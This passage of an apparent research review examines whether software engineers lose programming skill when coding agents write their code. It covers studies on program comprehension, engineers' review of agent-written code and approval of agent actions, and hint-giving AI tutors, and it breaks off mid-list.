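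Confidence may affect how carefully people supervise AI. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers about tasks they had done with AI. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. If confidence has these effects, an engineer whose skill is fading while her trust in the agent grows would have two reasons to check its work less. But this was a single survey in which people rated their own thinking, so it can't show that trust caused them to think less. They may have trusted AI most on easy tasks that needed little thought.

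Companies have more objective data, but it mostly measures the engineer and the AI together. Ed Frederici, chief technology officer of the software company Appfire, told IT Brew that rising numbers of defects or security incidents are a sign that a developer is losing ability. But the numbers might equally rise because the developer now has far more code written by an AI agent to check. Defects could also fall because a better model came out, even while the developer was forgetting how to debug.

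### What newcomers learn from colleagues

Experienced engineers also pass on their skill by answering questions and reviewing newcomers' code. At Anthropic, about half of interviewees said teamwork hadn't changed, but one employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad to get fewer questions from junior colleagues, but believed those colleagues got better answers and learned faster.

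Mentors in Google Summer of Code are less optimistic. Besides their interviews, Xing and colleagues analysed 194 replies on the programme's private mentor mailing list. Mentors teach largely by reviewing code, which works best when they know what the newcomer was trying to do. One said this had become harder because some newcomers no longer discussed their reasoning. Another had accepted an applicant with a convincing proposal, then found that the person couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code.

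Mentors responded by interviewing applicants and checking contributions more carefully, which took time they could have spent teaching. One organisation left the programme because the work exceeded its capacity. But AI also helped some mentors introduce newcomers to a project and do first checks of their code, and one mentor thought it helped newcomers ask more nuanced questions.

Each organisation's rules also mattered. Where AI-written code was banned, mentors had to work out whether newcomers had written their own code, which they found close to impossible. A rule that newcomers must understand their code was easier to enforce because mentors could ask them to explain it, and those conversations also taught the newcomers.

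Xing and colleagues didn't interview any newcomers, so their study can't show how much newcomers learned. If newcomers do learn less, an employer might not notice until today's experienced engineers leave and fewer people are ready to replace them as supervisors.

### The missing before-and-after test

To measure skill atrophy, researchers would need to test engineers without AI before and after months of working with agents. The long-running studies that Vella and Blincoe review instead measured things such as completed tasks, activity in code repositories and developers' opinions. Some were randomised field experiments in which researchers followed developers with and without an assistant for several months and counted the tasks they completed. Testing both groups without AI at the start and end would have shown whether the group with the assistant had lost any skill.

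Repeating such an experiment would be difficult now, because 96% of the working developers in the JetBrains survey use at least one AI tool. An employer could instead take engineers who already use agents and randomly assign half to program without AI one day a week. Everyone would take a supervised test without AI at the start and again six months later. It would cover writing, reading, debugging and design in a language they had used for years, so that a lower score couldn't just mean they had never learned the material. The test would have two versions, and half the engineers would take each version first, in case one was harder.

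If the engineers who carried on as usual did worse on the second test than on the first, and the others didn't, this would be good evidence of atrophy. Comparing only the final scores would not be enough, because a weekly day of practice might raise one group's skill without the other group losing any. Anyone whose score dropped could then program without AI for a week and take a third test, to see whether the skill came back as easily as the engineer at Anthropic expected. The researchers could also ask everyone to find faults in an agent's code, to see whether people who had lost skill had become worse at supervising agents.

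The usual formula gives the number of engineers needed in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting and r is the correlation between the first and second tests. The other numbers give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold. For a fairly small effect of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.7, each group needs about 89 people. Without the first test, each would need about 174.

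Vella and Blincoe lost 40% of their participants in six months. With similar losses, the experiment would have to start with about 300 engineers, which is feasible for a large software company. Engineers who rely most on AI by then might be the most likely to skip the second test, so the employer should hold it during working hours and keep individual results from managers.

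## How programmers understand code and what expertise adds

An engineer who has an agent write code still has to read it, and reading already took up much of the job before agents existed. In *Measuring program comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018) found that professional developers spent about 58% of their time understanding programs, often using web browsers and document editors as well as the code itself.

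Psychologists and computer scientists have studied how people read code since the 1970s. Their work bears on whether someone who mostly reads code can become or stay good at judging it.

### Two ways of reading a function

Suppose an agent adds this function to the weather program:

```python
def summarise(readings):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for reading in readings:
        if reading is not None:
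            total += reading
            count += 1
    return total / count
```

`None` is Python's marker for a missing value, and `total += reading` adds the reading to the total.

A novice will probably read the lines in order and trace an example. With the readings 10, `None` and 20, the total goes from 0 to 10 to 30, the count reaches 2, and the function returns 15. She may still have to work out that the function computes an average. An expert may guess this from the first two lines of the body, because code that starts a total and a count at zero often divides one by the other later. She glances at the last line to confirm the guess, then looks at the check for `None`, the only line an ordinary average wouldn't need. She may also notice that the function fails when every reading is missing, because it divides by zero.

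Expert programmers read code top-down. In a model that Ruven Brooks published in 1983, readers mostly start from a guess about what the program is for and look for "beacons", details that typically go with a particular operation. Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge* (1990) describes her experiment showing how such guesses form. Experienced programmers read Pascal programs one instruction at a time and said what they expected to come next. Their expectations were quite specific. For example, when they saw a variable called I start at 1, they expected a later line to add 1 to it. Having to talk may have led them to form more expectations than they normally would.

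Guessing what code does saves time only if the guess is right. The most skilled programmers tend to check their guesses against particular lines, while some less skilled professionals guess from variable names and never find out what the code does.

Readers can also work bottom-up, grouping lines into steps and steps into larger steps until they see what the code is for. Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, tested which groupings professionals form. Her 80 participants had at least three years' experience in the older languages COBOL or FORTRAN. They studied eight 15-line excerpts for four and a half minutes each, answering questions along the way. Then they saw single lines and pressed a key to show whether each had been in the excerpt.

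People recognise a line faster just after seeing one that they have stored close to it in memory. In `summarise`, `total = 0` belongs with `count = 0` if readers group lines by the step in which they run, and with `total += reading` if they group them by purpose. Pennington's programmers recognised a line 105 milliseconds faster after one from the same step than after one with the same purpose. That difference was only about 4% of the roughly 2.7 seconds a correct response took, and it narrowly missed statistical significance in a test of whether it would hold for other lines of code (p < 0.06). Among the quarter of programmers who understood the excerpts best, the difference was 237 milliseconds.

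Even professionals, then, seem to start by working out the order in which things happen. But participants saw the excerpts without the surrounding programs, so they had less to base a guess on than an engineer usually has. In a second study, 40 professionals read and then changed a longer program. They too first understood it as a sequence of steps, though their task seemed to affect how they thought about it later. The two accounts are compatible if people guess when a program looks familiar and build up from the lines when it doesn't.

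Pennington also points out that no single description of a program makes everything about it easy to see. For example, "calculates the average temperature" states the goal of `summarise` but not how it handles missing readings. A reviewer who reads only an agent's summary of its work may miss such details.

Researchers have learned little about expertise from brain imaging so far. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) cites a paper by Fedorenko and others whose title attributes code comprehension mainly to "domain-general executive brain regions", roughly the ones people use for many kinds of demanding tasks. This suggests that reading code is mentally demanding, but the location of brain activity can't show what an expert knows that a novice doesn't.

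### When code breaks the conventions

The best-known evidence on what experts know comes from *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (Soloway and Ehrlich, 1984). It proposes that experts have a stock of "plans", standard pieces of code for tasks such as counting items or keeping a running total. Experts also know the conventions for combining plans into programs, for example that a variable's name should reflect its purpose.

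To test this, they removed one line from short programs and asked novices and experts to fill it in, without telling them what the program was for. Some versions followed the conventions and others broke them. Experts did better than novices overall, but their performance dropped more when a program broke the conventions. In those cases, they tended to mistakenly fill in the line that a conventional program would have had.

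The following version of `summarise` shows how this can happen:

```python
def summarise(readings):
    total = 0
    count = -1
    for reading in readings + [0]:
        if reading is not None:
            total += reading
            count += 1
    return total / count
```

The program adds an extra 0 to the list and starts the count at −1 to make up for it, so it returns the same averages as before. If an expert had to fill in the line `count = -1`, they might well write `count = 0` without thinking, and the average of 10 and 20 would be 10. A novice who traced the program slowly would have a fair chance of getting it right.

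An earlier result supports the same explanation. According to Détienne, Shneiderman found in 1976 that experts remembered programs better than novices did, but not when the lines were jumbled. So experts do better because they recognise arrangements they have met before, not simply because they have better memories.

This knowledge should carry over to AI-written code as long as the code is conventional. Information about the code's purpose should help too. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) found in a controlled experiment that people understand a program better when they know which algorithms it uses. But expectations can also mislead experts. An expert who sees a familiar total and count may assume the rest is as usual and skim over the one line that isn't. Soloway and Ehrlich's experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because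 their participants supplied a missing line, whereas a reviewer can see the faulty one.

Familiar-looking code is especially risky when its parts are far apart. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, warn that programmers can misunderstand code when they rely only on local clues. In the earlier debugging example, nothing in `average` explained the error, because the fault was in `record`. In research by Littman and colleagues in the 1980s, some programmers traced the whole program before changing it, while others studied only the parts they expected to change. Oertel and colleagues cite this work to support the claim that incomplete understanding makes changes error-prone.

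### What a reviewer has to know

Pennington lists several kinds of knowledge that programmers need, including the language and its conventions, ways of designing programs, the real-world problem and the program's users. A reviewer of modern code also has to know about libraries and the rest of the system. Each kind raises different questions about `summarise`:

| Knowledge | Question | Where to find the answer |
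|---|---|---|
| Language | Does Python treat `None` differently from 0? | A reference book or a quick test |
| Libraries | Would a ready-made averaging function also skip missing readings? | The library's documentation |
| System | Do all stations send `None` for a missing reading? | The code that receives the data |
| Purpose | Is it acceptable to leave missing readings out? | The people who use the averages |

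Suppose one old station sends −999 when its sensor fails. The function will treat this as a temperature and report an absurdly cold average, although nothing is wrong with the function. If sensors instead fail mostly on the coldest nights, the averages will be too warm, and studying the code won't reveal this.

A chat assistant can usually answer questions about the language and popular libraries in seconds, and it can help with the system if it has access to the relevant code. Only somebody who knows what the averages are for can decide whether they are good enough.

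Expertise seems to help most with understanding the situation a program deals with. *Mental Representations Constructed by Experts and Novices in Object-Oriented Program Comprehension* describes an experiment in which experts and novices studied a database program for 35 minutes. The experts scored significantly higher on questions about that situation, but no higher on questions about the program text. A novice may therefore be able to explain each line of an agent's code but judge poorly whether it solves the right problem.

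### Programs that nobody has a theory of

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up, which he called their theory of the program. He considered code and documentation secondary.

A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify why it is the way it is, and see how best to adapt the program to a new demand. For `summarise`, she would know why stations lose readings and why the team chose to skip missing values instead of estimating them. She would also know what else has to change if stations begin to report every ten minutes instead of every hour.

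Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full code, extensive design notes and access to the first group. But several of its proposals made no use of features that the notes discussed at length, and relied instead on patches that would have ruined the design. The first group spotted these problems immediately and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

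His other example is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full-time for years. They relied almost entirely on what they knew about it and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the sites where it was installed had documentation and guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve.

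Naur calls a program alive while a team that has its theory controls changes to it. The program dies when that team breaks up, though it may keep running and producing useful results. The death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By this definition, a program that an agent wrote and nobody studied was never alive, even if it works well.

Naur thought that rebuilding a theory from documentation alone was "strictly impossible". He advised new teams to discard a dead program and solve the problem from scratch. Agents make rewriting much easier, but if an agent writes the replacement, the team still lacks a theory of the program.

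Naur's two examples come from his own experience and that of people he knew, and neither has a comparison group. The compiler might have deteriorated anyway, perhaps because its later programmers were in a hurry. He calls reviving a program's theory impossible because he thinks a theory depends on seeing similarities that nobody can put into words. But even if the original programmers can't write their theory down, a reader may form her own by working with the code. Naur accepts that a rebuilt theory might differ from the original and conflict with the program in places. This makes revival expensive and risky, but still possible.

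The essay *Holding A Theory* objects that Naur encourages readers to picture programmers alone with their theories. The objection is a little unfair, since Naur writes about teams and says newcomers must work closely with people who already have the theory. But he does treat the theory as something in each programmer's mind. A team could manage without anyone understanding the whole system if each member understands part of it and can ask the others about the rest.

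Some researchers now call the loss of such understanding cognitive debt. According to Oertel and colleagues, Storey (2026) uses the term for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. Tavantzis and colleagues (2026) reviewed practitioners' writing and found complaints about harder maintenance and knowledge scattered across teams. These complaints are opinions, but close to what Naur would have predicted.

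### Code written with AI, alone and by strangers

Oertel and colleagues provide the most useful measurements, because their participants searched for planted errors not only in their own two programs but also in one that they had never seen:

| | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with AI | Never saw it before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average search time | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
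| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

After working with the assistant, participants performed more like people who had written the code themselves than like people who had never seen it. Prompting, checking and fitting in the code apparently taught them a good deal. But the comparison with unseen code is uneven, because participants had never seen a correct version of that code and couldn't notice that something had changed. The unseen code also contained five errors instead of four. The experiment therefore can't show how well people would have done after carefully reading someone else's correct program.

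Memory partly explains why participants were better at finding errors in code they had written themselves. They said they had recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code written with AI. This part of the advantage would probably shrink over the following months, as people forgot the exact lines. Five participants said that making mistakes while writing the program had shown them where mistakes were likely, and that knowledge might last longer.

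Nine of the 33 people interviewed said AI-written code usually felt more like unfamiliar code, and eight, mostly less experienced, said this was because it differed from what they expected. One person found human-written code easier and gave the unseen program as an example, but an AI had written that program too. This fits Soloway and Ehrlich's account, in which familiarity with code matters more than who wrote it.

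Although people understood the code less well when they used AI, they ran the program and its tests about as often as they did without it, and ten admitted to checking the AI's code only superficially. One described the process as "tests pass, zap, done". The assistant saved them about ten minutes of programming on average, far more than the extra half-minute they later spent searching for errors. But they also missed more errors, even though each program was only a single method.

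People may also misjudge how well they understand other AI output. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested how well people understood AI-written Python postconditions, statements that should be true when a function finishes. A postcondition for `summarise` might be that the result lies between the lowest and highest readings. Postconditions could make AI-written code easier to check, but only if people understand them, and the study's title suggests that they often don't.

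Length also makes code harder to understand. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* (2026) found that the number of lines in a method correlates strongly with older measures of how hard code is to understand, and may explain some earlier results. Balepur and colleagues found that students understood an agent's code better when it was simpler. Comments tend to appear in long, complex code, so a method with many comments may need careful reading.

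### Whether reading can replace writing

Détienne, citing Pennington, holds that writing and reading code use the same kind of knowledge. If so, an engineer could keep her expertise by reviewing the code that agents write. An expert who recognises a running total presumably keeps her knowledge of that plan fresh, whoever wrote the code. Practice at tracing code has also helped students to write it. Even Naur thought that programmers build better theories if they are familiar with model solutions to typical problems, and they can gain some of that familiarity by reading.

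However, knowing the same facts doesn't make somebody equally fluent at both tasks. In the LISP experiments, people became fluent mainly in the direction they had practised. Naur compares learning a program's theory to learning to write or play an instrument, which students mostly do by practising under supervision. Oertel and colleagues' participants understood their code best when they had written it themselves.

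The experiments on experts can't show whether skill at reading programs depends on experience writing them, because the experts had presumably learned by writing. Someone who has never had to choose a starting value for a count may not notice that −1 is odd, or may notice without knowing why it matters. Researchers could test this by teaching one group of beginners only through reading, tracing and explaining programs, teaching another through writing them for the same number of hours, and then testing both groups on reading and writing.

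"Reading" also covers very different activities. Skimming and approving an agent's changes takes almost no problem solving, while predicting what `summarise` will return for a list of missing values, running it and explaining the result takes much more. The children who trained with Codex went further and changed each program by hand, and they did about as well on later tests as those who had written all their code themselves.

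An experienced engineer can probably learn a particular program through this kind of active reading, given time and somebody to ask about the program's purpose. The reading may also keep much of her general knowledge in use, though probably less of her fluency in writing code. For beginners, the evidence favours writing at least part of the code themselves, because they don't yet have the stock of plans that lets experts read quickly.

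## Reviewing code that an agent wrote

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft and found that most accepted AI producing work under their oversight. That oversight depends on developers noticing when the work is wrong.

In code review, a programmer reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the shared program. She usually looks at a diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and then approves the change or asks for corrections. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), Bacchelli and Bird found in 2013 that reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes. Reviewers then could ask the colleague who wrote the code, but when an agent wrote it, the reviewer may be the first person to look at it.

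A reviewer can miss a fault because she lacks the skill to recognise it, because she doesn't look carefully enough, or because she doesn't have time to read all the code. Only a lack of skill can result from atrophy or failed skill formation, so an engineer who approves a change without reading it may be as good a programmer as ever.

### Hidden defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested how often people catch an agent's mistakes when nothing draws attention to them. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, such as one that adds up charges and refunds for each member of a club.

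The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Its code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, the code had an obvious defect, such as returning nothing, so the automatic checks failed and showed a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent about it.

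One silent defect was in a function that reported the current status of each machine from a log. A similar mistake in the weather program might look like this:

```python
def latest(readings):
    current = {}
    for station, time, temperature in readings:
        if station not in current:
            current[station] = temperature
    return current
```

The function should return the most recent temperature from each station, but it returns whichever comes first in the list. A test will pass if each station has only one reading, or if a station has two and the newer one comes first. To find the defect, a reviewer has to try a list with the older reading first, or notice that the code never uses `time`.

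Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% for a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes to 75% for one that ignored refunds. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose and is a poor guide to how many defects engineers miss at work.

Participants seldom realised that something was wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had also made some effort to check. Dissanayake and colleagues used recordings and logs to trace how far each person got:

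| What happened when the silent defect remained | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In about two thirds of these cases, participants never tested anything specific to the task. Some only asked the agent to check its own code. One successful participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the function ignored capital letters, tested that, and found that the function failed.

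The amount of code can't explain these results, since each task involved a single short function. The misses must have come mainly from a lack of skill or attention, but the table doesn't show which. Someone who only reruns the supplied example may be unable to think of a better test, or may not have tried.

### Better programmers catch more

Participants who rated themselves as better at Python fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57% (p = 0.041 for the correlation). Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Knowing how to program therefore seems to help more than being used to delegating, but the beginner and advanced groups were very small. The beginners fixed about two defects out of 12, and the advanced programmers about eight out of 14.

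The comparison suggests that an engineer who slipped from the advanced to the intermediate level might catch fewer faults, though it doesn't measure skill atrophy. Advanced programmers may also differ from the others in how carefully they work.

Experiments in which participants are told to look for faults are better evidence about skill, because inattention is less likely to explain the faults they miss. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants searched for planted errors, and professional experience and general coding proficiency significantly influenced the results.

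*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* isolates judgment even more clearly by having 86 Python programmers each judge whether ten AI-written postconditions were correct. A wrong postcondition can look reasonable. For example, one might require an average temperature to be above the lowest reading and below the highest, which is false when all the readings are the same.

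Participants accepted 74% of the correct postconditions but also about 51% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident when judging either kind. They could partly tell the two apart, but they leaned towards accepting what they saw, which is dangerous in a reviewer. Adding plain-English explanations didn't help overall. With poor explanations, participants were less accurate than with good ones but more confident than with none.

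These programmers judged one short statement at a time and had no other task, so many of their mistakes probably came from a lack of skill. Many programmers rarely write postconditions and may never have learned to judge them well, so this doesn't show that AI eroded the skill.

### People who could have caught the fault

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. The researchers had randomised which set of tasks came first, so easier tasks don't explain the rise. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly.

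Nobody becomes a much better programmer within a single session, so many of the early misses were probably failures of attention. Participants did some extra checking in about 92% of cases in the first half and 91% in the second, but the share of cases in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. They apparently got better at choosing what to check and understanding the results. Because everyone received the feedback, some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of task rather than from the feedback.

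Participants also had little reason to be careful. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the consequences had been serious. In earlier interviews by the same team, one of 12 regular AI users admitted knowingly accepting work without evaluating it, and called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing a defect takes time, so this difference isn't good evidence that taking longer makes people catch more defects.

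The evidence that an obvious failure makes people more vigilant is weak. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that caution wears off after a single success, but the 11 cases come from only six people. When the silent defect came before the obvious one, participants fixed 39%. If caution had just worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%, so chance probably explains part of the drop.

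Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code may not make them look more closely either. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read code that people had written before October 2021, some of it labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but didn't scrutinise it differently.

### Approving what an agent does

An agent may also ask permission to run a command, read a file or use the internet. These actions can do damage that a diff won't show. For example, a command can delete data, and a file may contain passwords that the agent then exposes.

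In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, and the difference was not significant. Reviewing code carefully therefore doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about the actions they approve.

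Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. People who give agents more freedom may just hear about more problems, since knowing about incidents seems unlikely to make people careless.

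These results suggest that developers often choose not to look, rather than being unable to see the danger. That choice can be sensible for routine actions. The survey relied on self-reported habits and didn't measure whether any approved actions caused harm.

### More code than people can read

In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce, and 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These answers don't show how many faults got through as a result.

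Checking is also tiring. Although 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written was the activity most often rated this way, by 59%. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand (correlation 0.24).

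*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) measured people's mental workload as they read code with and without AI help, and found that the help increased it. According to the paper, this is probably because people still had to understand the code but also had to compare the AI's output with their own understanding. Participants who knew Java better read more efficiently without AI, but their experience didn't measurably reduce the extra workload. A participant in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), a study based on practitioners' accounts, similarly described working harder with AI because they were accountable for the result and had to check it line by line. Tired reviewers plausibly miss more, whatever their skill, but neither study provides evidence of this.

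Developers have found ways to reduce how much they need to check. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) observed 19 experienced developers supervising agents on their own projects, then analysed 102 Reddit discussions. It divides the work into seven stages: planning, monitoring the agent, waiting, reviewing the result, giving corrections, fixing code by hand, and updating the instructions and other files that guide later work. Some developers put most of their effort into a detailed plan so that less would go wrong. Others had a second agent review the first one's code before they looked at it.

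Park and colleagues adapted their stages from Thomas Sheridan's older account of how people supervise systems such as autopilots. Its last stage was learning, in which supervisors improved their own understanding for next time. Developers using agents often write the lesson into a file for the agent instead. That can keep the agent from repeating a mistake, but it may teach the developer less. Some developers deliberately work to maintain their understanding. One periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". The study describes how developers divide their effort but didn't measure which approach catches the most faults.

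AI reviewers can do part of the work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on real bugs from GitHub projects. The five most important findings from Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, covered 80% of the bugs that people found before the code was merged into the main program, and 64% of those that people found only afterwards. The second figure is more impressive, because those bugs had got past whatever review the project did. But the test could include only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, and a person may still have to decide which of the AI's findings are right. People and AI reviewers also tended to catch different bugs in the study, so using both should work better than using either alone.

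### When another developer takes over the code

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, found no clear sign that developers have more trouble extending code that others wrote with AI assistance. One might expect such trouble if the original developers approved code they didn't understand. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new participants each received one of these programs at random and extended it without AI.

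Those who received code written with AI took about as long as the others, and the quality of their finished programs didn't differ significantly. The researchers measured quality mainly with CodeHealth, a score that falls when code has features known to make it hard to maintain, such as deeply nested conditions. In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% lower with AI.

This is reassuring about the code, but less so about the programmers who wrote it. Everyone in the second phase was new to the program they received, whether or not AI had helped to write it, so the experiment couldn't detect whether programmers understand their own code less well after using an agent, as Balepur and colleagues found with students. That could still be a problem for a company where the original author normally maintains the code.

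The experiment has other limits. In the first phase, the researchers gave AI to people who already used it habitually and liked it, rather than assigning it at random, and these people may write different code from their colleagues. Many participants took breaks, so the researchers relied largely on those participants' own estimates of their working time, which makes a small difference harder to detect. Borg also works for CodeScene, the company that makes CodeHealth.

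Most importantly, the study took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Later evidence is less reassuring. He and colleagues, cited by Borg and colleagues, studied 806 GitHub projects and found that adopting the AI code editor Cursor sped up development but substantially increased code complexity and the number of warnings from automatic checks. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

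### Finding out why a reviewer missed a fault

The evidence supports both lack of skill and lack of attention as causes of missed faults. The evidence that reviewers also miss faults because they have too much code to review comes mostly from developers' own reports, although reviewers probably catch less when they don't have time to read everything. None of these studies followed reviewers over time, so they can't show whether anyone has become worse at finding faults.

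An employer could separate the causes by planting faults in an agent's changes and testing what helps reviewers find them. Suppose an engineer approves a long change that contains the faulty `latest` function. If she finds the defect when given another hour, she probably had too much code to review in the time. If extra time doesn't help but she finds it when told that one of the functions is wrong, she had the skill but wasn't using it. If she still can't find it when given only `latest` and plenty of time, she probably lacks the skill. The employer would need to assign the extra time or the warning to different engineers at random, since anyone who looks at the same code twice has a better chance the second time.

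Researchers could repeat the test a year later, with new faults of similar difficulty and a comparison group who kept programming by hand. This could show whether delegating most of their programming makes engineers worse at finding a fault even when they know where to look. If those who delegated still found faults when warned but increasingly missed them in ordinary reviews, more programming practice probably wouldn't help much. They would need smaller changes to review, more time, or a better reason to look carefully.

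## Teaching methods and tool designs meant to preserve skill

Engineers who miss faults because they lack skill need practice, and AI assistance tends to replace practice. Teachers and tool designers have tried to restore that practice, mostly by having the AI withhold answers or by making people work on its code before they can use it. The best evidence that this can prevent harm comes from school mathematics. Experiments with programmers have been smaller, with less clear results.

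### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, either GPT Base, which was much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints.

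Compared with the classes without AI, those with GPT Base got 48% higher grades in practice and 17% lower grades on the exam. Classes with GPT Tutor got 127% higher grades in practice and about the same grades on the exam.

The percentages are large partly because the grades were low. The preprint *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that students without AI averaged 32 out of 100 on the exam, so the 17% loss was 5.4 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval is a loss of about 1 to 10 points. For GPT Tutor, it runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2. The hints therefore prevented most or all of the loss, but students who used GPT Tutor learned no more than students with a textbook, even though they had more than doubled their practice grades.

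The two assistants differed only in the instructions that GPT-4 received with each problem. GPT Base received little more than the problem and a request to help the student. GPT Tutor had to ask what the student had tried before it helped, reveal as little as possible at first, and never give the full solution. Teachers also gave it the correct solution to each problem and a list of likely mistakes. In one problem, students had to find the line through a given point that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student hadn't started, GPT Tutor was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student thought the slope was 2, GPT Tutor was to warn them that the equation wasn't yet in the form that shows the slope.

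GPT Tutor was given the correct answer and instructed not to reveal it, and either could have helped. GPT Base was correct only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for answers. But students did not do significantly worse on an exam question when GPT Base tended to make logical errors on the matching practice problem, so its errors probably weren't the main reason they learned less. Most students with GPT Base simply asked for solutions, which suggests that they learned less because they missed the practice. They didn't notice that they had learned less, and the students with GPT Tutor wrongly believed that they had done better than the others.

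Programming teachers could prepare hints in the same way. For the program that lost the north station's reading, a teacher could note that the fault is in `record` and tell the assistant to ask anyone who wants to return 0 what the station measured. At work, nobody has written down the solution in advance. A current model could often find it, but a hint based on a wrong diagnosis could waste an hour of an engineer's time. She can check the advice by running her code, which a student with an algebra problem can't easily do. She can also get the answer from a different assistant, which the students at the school couldn't do because their laptops showed only the assigned one and staff watched the room.

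The trial is also limited as evidence about lasting skill, because students took each exam right after practising, on very similar problems. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*) that the team had tested one tool "with fairly simple prompt engineering" and that long-term learning needs much more study.

*How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?* (Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) tested a programming assistant that gives hints, with 19 students. The assistant, LeetCoach, asked guiding questions and did not write solutions even when students demanded them. Each student solved one problem alone, a second with LeetCoach and a third alone. The nine novices did substantially better on the third problem than on the first, and the ten advanced students improved less. But all three problems were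 on the same topic and every student used LeetCoach, so the novices may have improved just from practising.

### Making learners work on AI-written code

An assistant that never writes the code gives up much of the speed that makes it attractive. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, instead had the AI write the program but made students do something before they could use it. They built seven versions, in which students had to:

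- retype the code line by line
- put its scrambled lines in order
- find errors that the AI had inserted
- turn an outline into code
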